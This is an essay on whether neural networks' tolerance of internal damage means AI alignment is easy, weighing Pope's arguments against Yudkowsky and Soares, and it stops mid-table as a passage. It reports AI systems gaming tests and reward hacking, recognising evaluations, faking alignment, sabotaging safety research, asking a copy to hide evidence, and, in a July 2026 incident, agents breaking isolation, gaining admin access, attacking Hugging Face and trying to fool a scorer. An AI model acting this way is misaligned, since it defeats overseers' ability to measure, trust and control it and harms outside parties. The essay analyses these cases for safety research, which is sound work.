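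Later work has partly explained why the arithmetic works. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that when two models start from the same original, the internal features of the combined model are close to the sum of theirs. The general formula in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives each task its own multiplier, which lets developers favour one task over another. But task vectors interfere with one another, as the third weight in the example did, and the ways of combining them still don't produce a merged model as good at each task as a specialist, according to *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025).

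### Joining, enlarging and adjusting

Pope's third observation is that people can stitch different models together without retraining. He compares this to switching encryption algorithms halfway through a message, or to welding the top of one rocket to the bottom of another. In the experiment he cites, researchers joined parts of models from separate training runs. Two such models usually store what they learn in different places, so one model can't directly use the other's internal numbers. But if both have learned that a wolf is more like a dog than like a teapot, researchers can describe each item by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, and the two models' descriptions will roughly match.

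Averaging the weights of two models also works in some cases. For two models fine-tuned from the same original, it is just task arithmetic with λ = ½:

½(θ(A) + θ(B)) = θ(original) + ½(τ(A) + τ(B))

Averaging can fail badly when the weights lack that shared starting point. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, found that averaging the weights of two layers within a model can distort its output enormously, even when replacing one of those layers with the other barely changes the output.

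The fourth observation is that neural networks often get easier to get right as they get bigger. Pope says that larger models learn faster and are more robust, whereas larger rockets and larger programs are usually harder to get right. Size does help models withstand some kinds of damage, but it makes little difference to others. Researchers often measure damage by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. *PIP* (2025) reports that removing about 30% of each model raised perplexity from 16.9 to 98.9 in an OPT model with 1.3 billion weights, but only from 13.2 to 35.3 in one with 6.7 billion. When Sun and colleagues skipped layers in versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, taking the same share in each version, all three declined at much the same rate.

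Neither experiment involved an attacker, so they can't show that a larger model is harder to attack. Pope himself reports that in early 2023 ChatGPT kept the vast majority of ordinary conversations within OpenAI's intended limits, but a clever prompter could quickly get it to break them. ChatGPT was one of the larger models of its day, so scale alone was evidently not enough to prevent this.

Finally, Pope says developers can double a model's size or its training data, or change other settings, and "things usually won't explode". He says a rocket would explode if someone randomly doubled its fuel tanks. It might instead be too heavy to lift off, but he is right that it wouldn't fly.

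The comparison is a little unfair to rockets, though. After doubling the size of a network, developers train it from the beginning, and gradient descent fits every weight to the new size. An engineer who redesigned the engines and frame to suit the bigger tanks might also end up with a working rocket, but training does the refitting automatically. Pope could accept this description, because alignment relies on training too, and a process that adapts to changes is a better tool than one that people have to redo by hand. But gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so it won't remove a fault in the model's aims that doesn't raise the loss.

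### Where networks do break

Some settings have a cliff edge. Take the simplest possible case, a single weight *w* with a loss of ½*w*². The slope of the loss is *w*, so the training rule from the start of this report becomes

new *w* = *w* − η*w* = (1 − η)*w*

The best value of *w* is 0. With a step size η of 0.5, each step halves the distance to it. Doubling η to 1 reaches it in one step. With η = 1.25, the weight overshoots but still gets closer to 0, since each step multiplies it by −0.25. Doubling η again to 2.5 multiplies the weight by −1.5 at each step, and after 20 steps it is more than 3,000 times farther from 0 than when it started. Real networks are more complicated, but their developers also have to keep the step size below a limit. People who say that doubling a setting changes little are usually well inside the safe range.

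A network can also depend heavily on a few of its weights. In 2025, Yu and colleagues identified "super weights", individual weights whose removal makes a model's predictions worse by orders of magnitude. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested this by setting such weights to zero. In OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, perplexity jumped from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on four-option science questions fell less, from 73.3% to 60.5%, perhaps because the model only had to rank the given answers. Perplexity worsened drastically in all five models for which they used the locations Yu and colleagues had published.

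In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights and found no measurable effect. This shows that size is a poor guide to which weights are critical, but a different search might still find critical weights in those models.

The same researchers tried training only the super weights. Accuracy fell to chance, and when they also trained the neighbouring weights, one run's loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92. Training an equal number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers improved the model. These results show that "randomly change what you're doing" works better when the change really is random, but the training runs were small and unusual, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary ones fail.

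A damaged model can also lose only a few points on its average score while one of its abilities collapses. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models in seven ways, including adding noise, removing layers and compressing the weights. The models kept the capitals of well-known countries longest and lost facts with rare answers first. They could often still choose the right answer from a list after they could no longer write it in a required format.

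This partly helps Pope's case, since engineers prefer failures they can predict. Short-answer abilities failed in much the same order under four kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90, and Wang and Bagci could use damage to some models to predict what would happen to others. But the order didn't hold for longer tasks such as writing code. The study also measured abilities rather than aims, so we can't tell from it whether a damaged model would lose its honesty before or after its knowledge of geography.

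### Capability and steering

The main reply to Pope is that his examples concern capability, while the rocket analogy concerned alignment. A commenter made this point in an online discussion of his fuel-tank contrast. Doubling the thrust in a manoeuvre, or the angle of the craft, will make a rocket miss the moon even if nothing explodes, unless the rocket can correct its own errors. A defender of Pope answered that gradient descent does correct errors.

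Both have a point. Most of the evidence above concerns whether a network still performs well. Sun and colleagues tested their rearranged model on science questions, common sense, maths, pronouns and missing words, none of which would reveal a change in its aims. But the subtraction of toxicity is evidence about steering, and it is encouraging, because a crude edit changed the model's behaviour in the intended direction and left the rest almost unchanged. Gradient descent does correct errors, but only those that affect its training score.

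Pope's observations weaken one part of the stress argument. Soares reasoned that extreme conditions turn small faults into explosions. In a network, a small random fault in the middle layers mostly causes a small decline in performance, so the comparison to a rocket destroyed by one cracked seal fits networks badly. But Soares's own example of a small fault was a slight error in the objective of a very capable system, and swapping layers doesn't test the effects of such an error.

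### Random changes and chosen changes

A secure system has to behave well on inputs that someone or something has chosen because they cause failure. Pope's examples show that networks tolerate changes to their own parts, which is a different kind of robustness. The examples would be good evidence against the security comparison if networks that tolerate such changes usually also behaved well on inputs chosen to make them fail.

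A rough calculation suggests that they come apart, and that the gap widens with size. Suppose an output of the model depends on *d* numbers, and *g* is the list of slopes, which shows how strongly the output responds to each number. A small change δ shifts the output by about *g*·δ, the sum of each slope times the matching change. If somebody chooses δ to line up with *g*, the shift is

|*g*| × |δ|

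where the bars mean length. If δ points in a random direction, most of its effects cancel, and the typical shift is only

|*g*| × |δ| ÷ √*d*

For a model with 7 billion weights, √*d* is about 84,000, so by this estimate a chosen change to the weights can have about 84,000 times the effect of a random change of the same size. The number should not be taken literally, because the slopes stay constant only for small changes. But it helps explain how a network can tolerate a great deal of random damage and still be easy to alter on purpose.

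In the toxicity experiment, Ilharco and colleagues also added a random vector as long as the task vector, as a control. The share of toxic output stayed at 4.8%. Adding the task vector itself, which is equivalent to fine-tuning on toxic comments, raised it to 57%. Testing only the random vector would have suggested that GPT-2's low toxicity was very robust. Random tests would also overlook the super weights, since a fault that deletes one of 7 billion weights at random will almost certainly miss them.

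Those are changes to weights, while an attacker usually controls only the input, but the same calculation applies to inputs. With an image of a million pixel values, an attacker who chooses the change would have an advantage of about 1,000 over random noise. The calculation applies less neatly to text, because an attacker can't change a word by a thousandth and has to search among whole words instead. That search can still succeed, as the clever prompters showed with ChatGPT.

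Some evidence, however, suggests that robustness to damage and robustness to attack could have a common cause. Wang and Bagci found that an ability survives damage longer when the undamaged model scores the right answer far above the next-best one. A wide margin should also make the model harder to attack.

Garcia's results provide a small test of whether good average behaviour predicts good worst-case behaviour. For each of the 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, he copied one layer's weights over the other's and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed on 100 prompts, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The most similar pair had an average divergence of 0.036 and a worst case of 0.25. Another pair had almost the same average, 0.042, but a worst case of 1.00. Yet ranking all the pairs by their average gave nearly the same order as ranking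 them by their worst prompt, with a correlation above 0.92. The average is therefore some guide to the worst case among 100 prompts. It is a much poorer guide to the worst prompt somebody could find by searching, which Garcia didn't do.

Even among accidental disturbances, robustness to one kind doesn't reliably predict robustness to another. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small language models text with six kinds of fault, such as typos and shuffled words. Each kind had a distinct pattern of effects, which was only partly the same across models. They warn that a claim of robustness based on one measure can mislead. Pope's claim that larger models are "more robust" could mislead in this way, because he doesn't say what they are robust to.

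Tolerance to internal change is therefore weak evidence that a network will withstand inputs selected to make it fail. It would be stronger evidence if nothing in alignment selected for failures, but whether anything does depends on how training works, and a network's tolerance to missing layers doesn't show that.

### Fragile like a Boeing 747?

John David Pressman, another critic of the pessimists, thinks neural networks are fairly robust. When researchers disable part of a network, later parts often make up for the loss, and adding random noise to the numbers that represent words can even improve a model. He thinks the pessimists mistakenly treat networks as "basically fragile in the same way that a Boeing 747 is fragile", as if removing a few parts would stop them from working.

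The 747 is an odd example of a fragile machine, since it has four engines and can fly on three. Its engineers built in this redundancy deliberately, whereas networks acquire theirs through training. But the 747 shows that tolerance to lost parts is not unique to machine learning. Many engineered systems have it, and their makers still worry about sabotage.

Pressman also thinks pessimists overstate the importance of freak failures. His example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string of letters that caused some language models to respond bizarrely. The string had its own token, left over from an earlier version of the data, but the models had never trained on it, so it was close to random input. Pressman calls this an ordinary software error that reveals nothing deep about neural networks, and he expects the number of such cases to be limited.

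His explanation is convincing, but it would not reassure a security engineer. Most break-ins exploit ordinary software errors, and an attacker who knows the string can enter it as often as they like. Knowing whether the failure is typical of neural networks helps a lot in predicting everyday behaviour, but hardly helps in deciding whether someone can exploit it. Deliberate changes can also have unexpectedly broad effects, since fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

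Another of Pressman's observations can be used against his argument. He says that nearly every experienced researcher has written a training program with several errors that partly cancelled out, so the system still worked and the researcher noticed only later. More often, a mistake in the code just makes the model perform a bit worse. This tolerance also makes mistakes easy to miss. A serious fault in a rocket is usually obvious, but a fault in how a training run rewards the model may produce a chatbot that is slightly worse or looks fine, and the developers may have no reason to look for the problem.

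### The sceptics' record

Yudkowsky had said that optimists were waiting for reality to turn them into "grizzled old cynics". Pope replies that, in machine learning, the cynics have often been wrong.

His main example is the theorists' failed prediction that very large networks would memorise their training data. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through almost any ten points and still swing wildly between them. A network with more weights than training examples seemed likely to behave similarly, giving perfect answers on the training data and nonsense elsewhere. One likely reason this didn't happen is that gradient descent, as Pope notes elsewhere, strongly favours simple solutions. Among the many settings of the weights that fit the data, it tends to find one that also behaves sensibly between the training examples.

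Yudkowsky once shared some of this scepticism. In an older passage that Pope quotes, he mocked people who expected intelligence to emerge from a network because it was parallel and interconnected like a brain, and called this "science by voodoo doll". His criticism of arguing from analogy was fair, but a poor argument can still have a true conclusion, and neural networks went on to produce much of what he doubted they would.

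The other example is Yudkowsky's mistake about generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Yudkowsky brought them up while disputing a plan by Paul Christiano, which he thought required complicated recursive training to work after about six months of effort. He argued that in a world where that plan succeeded, generative adversarial networks would also have worked on the first try, because such a world would have a lower "general Murphy parameter", meaning that fewer things would go wrong.

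Since these networks did work almost at once, Yudkowsky's argument loses its force. He had used their supposed difficulty as a sign of how unforgiving machine learning is, and their quick success is a sign that it is more forgiving than he believed. It doesn't follow that Christiano's plan would succeed. Yudkowsky had claimed that if the plan works, then these networks worked the first time, and the converse could still be false.

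Pope concludes that intuitions about how hard alignment is should come mostly from experience with machine learning, where there are many more cases to learn from. The failed prediction about memorising is the more relevant of his two examples, because alignment also depends on generalisation. Developers train good behaviour in some situations and need it in others. Theorists underestimated how well networks apply what they learn to new examples, and pessimists could be making the same error about values. However, the theorists were mostly wrong about new examples that resembled the old ones, while the pessimists worry about situations unlike any in training, such as one where the AI could no longer be stopped.

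The two kinds of research also differ in how quickly researchers discover mistakes. The inventor of generative adversarial networks could tell within a day that his method worked, because anyone can look at the pictures it generates. But Pope himself says that researchers usually disagree about what a reported success or failure in alignment means.

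## Whether training an AI has an adversary

Security engineers worry about rare failures because attackers go looking for them. If nothing goes looking for the rare failures of alignment, much of the comparison with security falls away. Pope argues for this in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* by asking what a 99% success rate is worth. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But an alignment technique that gives an AI decent values 99% of the time is "very close to a full alignment solution", since gradient descent won't change its tendencies afterwards to defeat the technique. In steps:

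1. In security, a 99% success rate soon collapses, because attackers adapt.
2. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat an alignment technique.
3. Nothing else in training does so either.
4. So a technique that works 99% of the time will go on working 99% of the time.

Gradient descent is a fixed rule for changing weights, so step 2 is true, and Pope's critics mostly accept it. Step 3 is more doubtful, because the adversary could be an outside user, training's search for high scores, a model that has already become misaligned, or a model that can detect when people are testing it.

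### 99% of what?

A 1% failure rate can be reassuring or disastrous, depending on what it is a percentage of.

| What fails 1% of the time | How often it happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Once | 1% chance of a misaligned model |
| A training run whose model then runs as a million copies | Once | 1% chance that all the copies are misaligned, 99% chance that none are |
| A defence, each time somebody attacks it | 100 independent attacks | 63% chance that at least one succeeds |
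| A model, each time it acts | 10,000 independent actions | About 100 failures |

The 63% figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. It understates the problem, because an attacker who succeeds once can repeat the attack. In the last case, with 10,000 actions, the chance of no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. To have a 99% chance of avoiding any failure in that case, a model could fail only about once in a million actions.

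Pope's 99% is the probability that a training run produces an aligned model, so it doesn't depend on how many copies developers make. The number of copies does affect what happens if the model is misaligned. If copies went wrong independently, about 10,000 in a million would be misaligned, and the other 990,000 could monitor them. But when the fault is in the weights that all the copies share, there are no aligned copies to notice it.

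The 10,000 actions are less of a problem for Pope than they seem. Someone with good values can sometimes be short with a colleague and apologise afterwards, and a well-meaning AI could likewise correct many of its own mistakes. But good behaviour in 99% of conversations doesn't show that a model belongs to the 99% of training runs that went well, either.

Pope expects that developers could push a 99% method close to 100%. In a footnote, he suggests training several models, having them check one another and searching for inputs on which they disagree. If three models each had an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least two were misaligned would be about 0.03%. But the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment also worked separately, and their programs still failed together. Models that learn from the same flawed scores would probably share the flaw. If even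 a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the chance that at least two models are misaligned rises to at least 0.1%, over three times as high but still far below 1%.

Somebody also has to verify that the method works 99% of the time. It takes about 300 straight successes to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a method that fails 1% of the time would still succeed 300 times in a row about 5% of the time. No company trains its largest model 300 times, so the estimate would have to come from smaller models. Researchers would also need a clear way to tell which of those models had failed, and Pope himself thinks alignment research mostly lacks one.

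### Users who look for flaws

Pope grants that outside users can be adversaries, and says ChatGPT became much harder to manipulate after OpenAI trained it against the tricks people had used. Computer security usually works the same way, with defenders fixing the holes that attackers reveal. Both sides therefore accept the comparison to security for outside users, but disagree about how much it matters for alignment.

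In an online argument about Pope's essay, a critic listed AI systems that people could fool, including programs that read handwritten digits and programs that play Go better than any human. Someone replied that hardly any of these were cases of misalignment. That is right, since a Go program that loses to an odd strategy is still playing to win. But if someone sends an AI assistant a message that tricks it into emptying its owner's bank account, the owner loses the money whatever the assistant's values were.

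Pope's better reply is that people aren't perfectly robust either. He thinks that some inputs, such as extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion, would make any human behave badly, however moral. We don't conclude that everyone is misaligned. He argues that what matters is whether somebody seeks out or avoids such situations. A driver who knows that she is dangerous when tired can take a taxi. Similarly, an AI that wants to avoid manipulation will take steps to protect itself, and Pope believes that this wish is far easier to instil than perfect immunity. He thinks ChatGPT and GPT-4 arguably had a weak form of it in 2023, judging by their answers to questions about manipulation, although they couldn't yet make themselves more resistant.

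This is a good answer to anyone who demands a model that nobody can ever fool, but it is less reassuring about attackers, who have advantages over a model that they don't have over a person. A con artist who fails puts his victim on guard and may get only two or three tries. An attacker who fails with a chatbot can usually open a new conversation, in which the model has no record of the last one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker will succeed at least once about 3% of the time with three tries and 63% of the time with 100. A model's answers about manipulation are also weak evidence of what it would do, since its developers trained it to give good answers. Better evidence would be how a model acts when a bad influence comes within reach, as happened to a large number of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

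### The search for a high score

A footnote to Soares's 2017 talk describes a search that was too simple to be hostile. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. A genetic algorithm tries many designs, keeps the ones that score best, makes slightly altered copies of those and repeats. The resulting design used the circuit's own tracks as a radio to pick up an oscillating signal from the test equipment and play it back, without using the capacitor on the chip.

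The algorithm, which had no concept of cheating, kept whatever scored well, and relaying a signal scored as well as producing one. Soares adds that the algorithm might have behaved as intended in a computer simulation. But the real circuit could do things its designers hadn't thought of, and even a crude search found one. He expects a much smarter search to find stranger ones.

Machine learning researchers call the same thing reward hacking: a model scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. A simplified calculation shows how a rare loophole can become a habit. Suppose a model in training cheats on one coding task in 1,000. Cheating always earns a score of 1, while honest work earns 0.5 on average. If each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by the ratio of the two scores, the odds double every time:

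odds of cheating after *n* rounds = (1 ÷ 999) × 2ⁿ

The model starts out honest 99.9% of the time, but it cheats about half the time after ten rounds and 99.9% of the time after 20. Nobody attacks it, and the training rule never changes. Real training is messier, but it pushes in the same direction. Pope described this kind of collapse as something that happens in security.

The same calculation can also support Pope's view. Suppose the developers add a check that catches nine cheats in ten, at random, and scores them zero. Cheating now earns only 0.1 on average, so its odds fall by a factor of five each round and it soon dies out. An imperfect check is therefore good enough if its misses are random. But suppose there are ten equally common ways to cheat, and the check always catches nine of them and never the tenth. The tenth still earns a full score, so its odds still double each round.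 It starts at one attempt in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, which delays its spread by only three or four rounds. One consistent gap can thus defeat the whole check, much as one flaw in a disk's protection exposed all of Amber's hidden keys.

But training can only reinforce what a model tries. If the model in the example never cheats, its odds of cheating start at zero, and doubling them leaves them at zero. Pope uses a similar argument to defend part of a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and rewarding them when people are happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he thinks the objection wrongly assumes that a trained agent wants the highest possible reward. In his view, rewards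 reinforce the kind of thinking that led to them in training, so an agent that was never rewarded for making molecular faces has no particular reason to start.

If Pope is right, developers only have to close the loopholes that a model finds during training. That makes their task easier, but less so as models improve, because a more capable model tries more things and finds more loopholes.

Recent models find plenty of them. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

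| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The uncertainty around the middle figure runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, METR thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR wanted to know how good the model was at software, but the model's search for a high score made that hard to measure. Bird and Layzell had a similar problem when their search for an oscillator produced a radio.

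This supports Soares's claim that capable systems search for loopholes on their own, without an enemy. It is weaker evidence about training, because METR saw the cheating in tests on a finished model. METR also warns that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats. Training that rewarded cheating is a likely explanation, but METR didn't investigate it.

In the comments on Pope's essay, a critic and a defender nearly agreed on this. The defender said that the laws governing training are not "thinking back". The critic accepted that and described training as a neutral search for a program that does well on the given data and scores, but argued that people who set up such a search still have to reason about what it will find. Training isn't an adversary, but its designers need at least one habit that people learn from dealing with adversaries, which is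 to ask what would score well besides the thing they want.

### A model that has become misaligned

Pope accepts that a catastrophic failure of alignment would create an adversary, the misaligned AI. He denies that this makes alignment research adversarial today, since the AI "does not reach out from the space of possible failures" to interfere with the research. An AI that doesn't exist yet can't interfere, but training happens in stages, and a model that became misaligned at an early stage might influence the later ones.

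Some alignment researchers think gradient descent is likely to produce an intelligence inside the network that manipulates the rest of its training for its own ends. Pope disagrees. He says the arguments for this often rely on bad comparisons with evolution and unproven claims about which solutions gradient descent favours, and that such an intelligence would have few ways to affect training. He also finds the human equivalent implausible, and asks whether a person's visual cortex could merely pretend to share the aim of modelling what the eyes see. A commenter agreed that this would be strange, but suggested that the higher parts of the mind do something similar when people cling to harmful stories about themselves.

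Experiments have tested a simple version of the idea. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had described "optimization demons", patterns that exploit flaws in a search process to keep themselves going. Someone writing as DaemonicSigil then built an artificial case in which gradient descent produced one. That case had only 16 dimensions, or numbers to adjust. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini raised the number to 1,000 and got very different results, which weakly suggested that demons become rarer as dimensions are added. Large networks have billions of dimensions, so this somewhat supports Pope's view. He doesn't claim that it is conclusive, because both setups were far from normal practice and people disagreed about what the results meant.

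A model could also become misaligned without any such parasite. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. The model then began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and sabotaging AI safety research. An ordinary search for a high score, with no adversary involved, had produced a model that acted somewhat like an adversary. Researchers have found similarly broad effects from fine-tuning on other narrow tasks.

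The experiment also offers some support for the optimists' view. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. Changing the instructions is an ordinary engineering fix, and no adversary defeated it. The researchers had also made it easy for the model to learn to cheat, to study what followed, so their result shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment but doesn't show how often it does.

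A misaligned model may be able to influence its successor's training even if it can't influence its own. Pope's essay lists methods that developers have already tried, including having language models rewrite their own training data. He counts Constitutional AI, an alignment method from Anthropic, as a mixture of this and reinforcement learning. A model that helps prepare training data could pass on a fault unintentionally.

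This affects the 99% figure. Suppose each new generation of models has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a generation that goes wrong spoils all the later ones. After ten generations, the chance that something has gone wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The risk would be lower if each sound generation helped people align the next one, as Shah hoped, because the 1% would then fall with each generation. The evidence so far doesn't show whether the harm from bad generations or the help from sound ones is larger.

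### A model that recognises tests

Developers mostly rely on testing the model to learn whether an alignment technique has worked. If the model can detect a test and behaves better because of it, a technique might appear to work 99% of the time when it actually works less often.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training cut these actions sharply. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and models were less likely to act covertly when they thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the test, though the researchers couldn't say how much.

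This can happen without any hostility in the training process, because tests select for whatever passes them. Imagine 100 models, of which 90 are aligned, nine are misaligned and fail a test, and one is misaligned but recognises the test and passes. If the developers discard the nine that failed, only one of the remaining 91 is misaligned, which cuts the rate from 10% to about 1%. But large models are expensive, so suppose the developers instead retrain the nine until they pass. Six become aligned, and three stay misaligned but learn to recognise the test. All 100 models now pass, but four are misaligned, and running the same test again won't find them.

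METR raises a worry of this kind about GPT-5.6 Sol. It observed that the model was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Still, because the model's bad behaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had caught it, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR said it could become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

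How reassuring a model's good behaviour is depends on how it came about. Without that distinction, this reasoning can seem unfalsifiable, because it treats bad behaviour as reassuring and good behaviour as alarming. METR credits OpenAI with not training the model on its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Training that penalised suspicious reasoning might teach a model to hide it. A clean record is therefore stronger evidence when the developers have left the reasoning alone than when they have trained repeatedly against the monitor that keeps the record. METR thinks testing before release can't settle which of these is happening, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

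METR had limited access and worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The evaluation tested the model's capabilities rather than its alignment.

Test awareness weakens Pope's argument more than attacks by clever users do. He can concede that users attack models and still say that developers know how to give a model good values. But if models recognise tests, developers can't be sure they know how, because the 99% figure comes from tests.

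### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

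Many of these agents had tasks that the test's makers had accidentally made impossible. Within hours the group worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to review the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to fool this scorer. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so an agent could have cheated successfully just by submitting its answer.

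The agents' motive looks much more like getting a high score than hostility. METR found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to trick the scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that a search for attempts to deceive humans found only rare cases. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description.

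Another of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A reader responded that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do so. This fits most of what METR found, but some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and METR noticed that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help the others.

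Hugging Face's engineers faced an adversary whatever the motive was. The attacking agents also adapted, which Pope considers distinctive of security. OpenAI had already found agents misusing the same internal system at the start of July. It worked on the weakness that had given them administrator access and replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages the agents had left there. OpenAI approved new experiments on July 7. By the evening of July 8, a new set of agents was communicating through the replacement, and toward the end of the period METR studied, which closed on July 13, agents had administrator access again. The new agents found similar workarounds because they had similar obstacles and abilities. Nothing suggests that they were retaliating against OpenAI's security team.

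The agents were more effective than the table's 100 separate attackers because they shared their discoveries. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99.999%, and the others could then use the method it posted. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them at once. The next day, the same agent found a way to extract files, and hundreds of others were soon using it.

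The incident also tests Pope's hope that models will steer away from influences that corrupt them. In 2023 he could point out that ChatGPT wasn't trying to manipulate itself, and that the pressure came from users. Here the pressure came from other agents, some of which pushed their peers to sacrifice their runs for the group. Most agents that discovered the shared channel reacted with excitement. Of the 533 that were active on it when the attack took off, over 90% joined in, although their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out.

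This evidence does not support conclusions about every model, because most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI called "highly persistent". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%. The investigators also relied heavily on AI systems to read the material because there was so much of it, and they describe those systems as often unreliable.

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has said separately that agents were already using unsanctioned channels during training in May. Training may therefore have rewarded some of this behaviour, but nobody outside the company has shown that it did. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether a developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

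The answer would help decide between Pope and his critics. If investigators could identify the runs that rewarded cheating, OpenAI could close those loopholes, train the model again and check whether it still cheated. Pope's argument predicts that the cheating would mostly disappear and not return, because gradient descent doesn't try to get around the fix. If the cheating came back through loopholes that nobody had noticed, a 99% fix would be about as little use in alignment as it is in security.

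## Evolution and child-rearing as rival comparisons for training

Rockets and password files have no aims, so they can't show how training might give an AI its aims. Evolution and upbringing have both produced creatures with aims. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare training to evolution, which makes alignment look hard, while Pope prefers to compare it to upbringing, which makes alignment look manageable.

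### Contraception and ice cream

Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures pass on their genes, either through their own offspring or through relatives. Biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness. Yet selection produced humans who use contraception and like ice cream. Chapter four of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", applies this to AI. In steps:

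1. Natural selection shaped humans for one thing, passing on their genes.
2. Humans came to want other things that used to go along with it, such as sex and sweet food.
3. Once humans could invent contraception and artificial sweeteners, they got those things without passing on more genes.
4. Training shapes an AI for a score, so expect the AI to want things that merely go along with a good score, and to pursue them separately once it can.

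Describing the book on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares emphasized how small deviations can grow. He said an AI may do mostly what its developers want while it is weak and in training, but slight deviations at that stage can become very large once it is smarter. The economist Robin Hanson's paraphrase, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), emphasizes the difficulty of prediction instead. In his version, even if you know how selection or training shaped a mind, you can predict little about what it will want elsewhere. For example, few people could have foreseen sucralose or the peacock's taste for giant tails.

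People disagree about how badly evolution failed to make humans pursue fitness. There are over eight billion humans, and many of them want children. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares makes two claims. The first, which he hopes nobody disputes, is that people trade fitness against other things. The second, which is more controversial, is that if an AI valued goodness only as much as humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The argument for doom needs the second, stronger claim. People also disagree about what counts as success in evolution. According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, selection acts on genes as units of heredity, not as particular molecules. On that view, people who replaced their DNA with some other carrier of the same traits wouldn't have failed by evolution's standard.

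### Pope's three levels

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope says that comparisons with evolution tell us "roughly nothing" about how hard alignment is. He divides every learner, human or artificial, into three levels:

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
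| Bottom | Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | Numbers passing through the layers |

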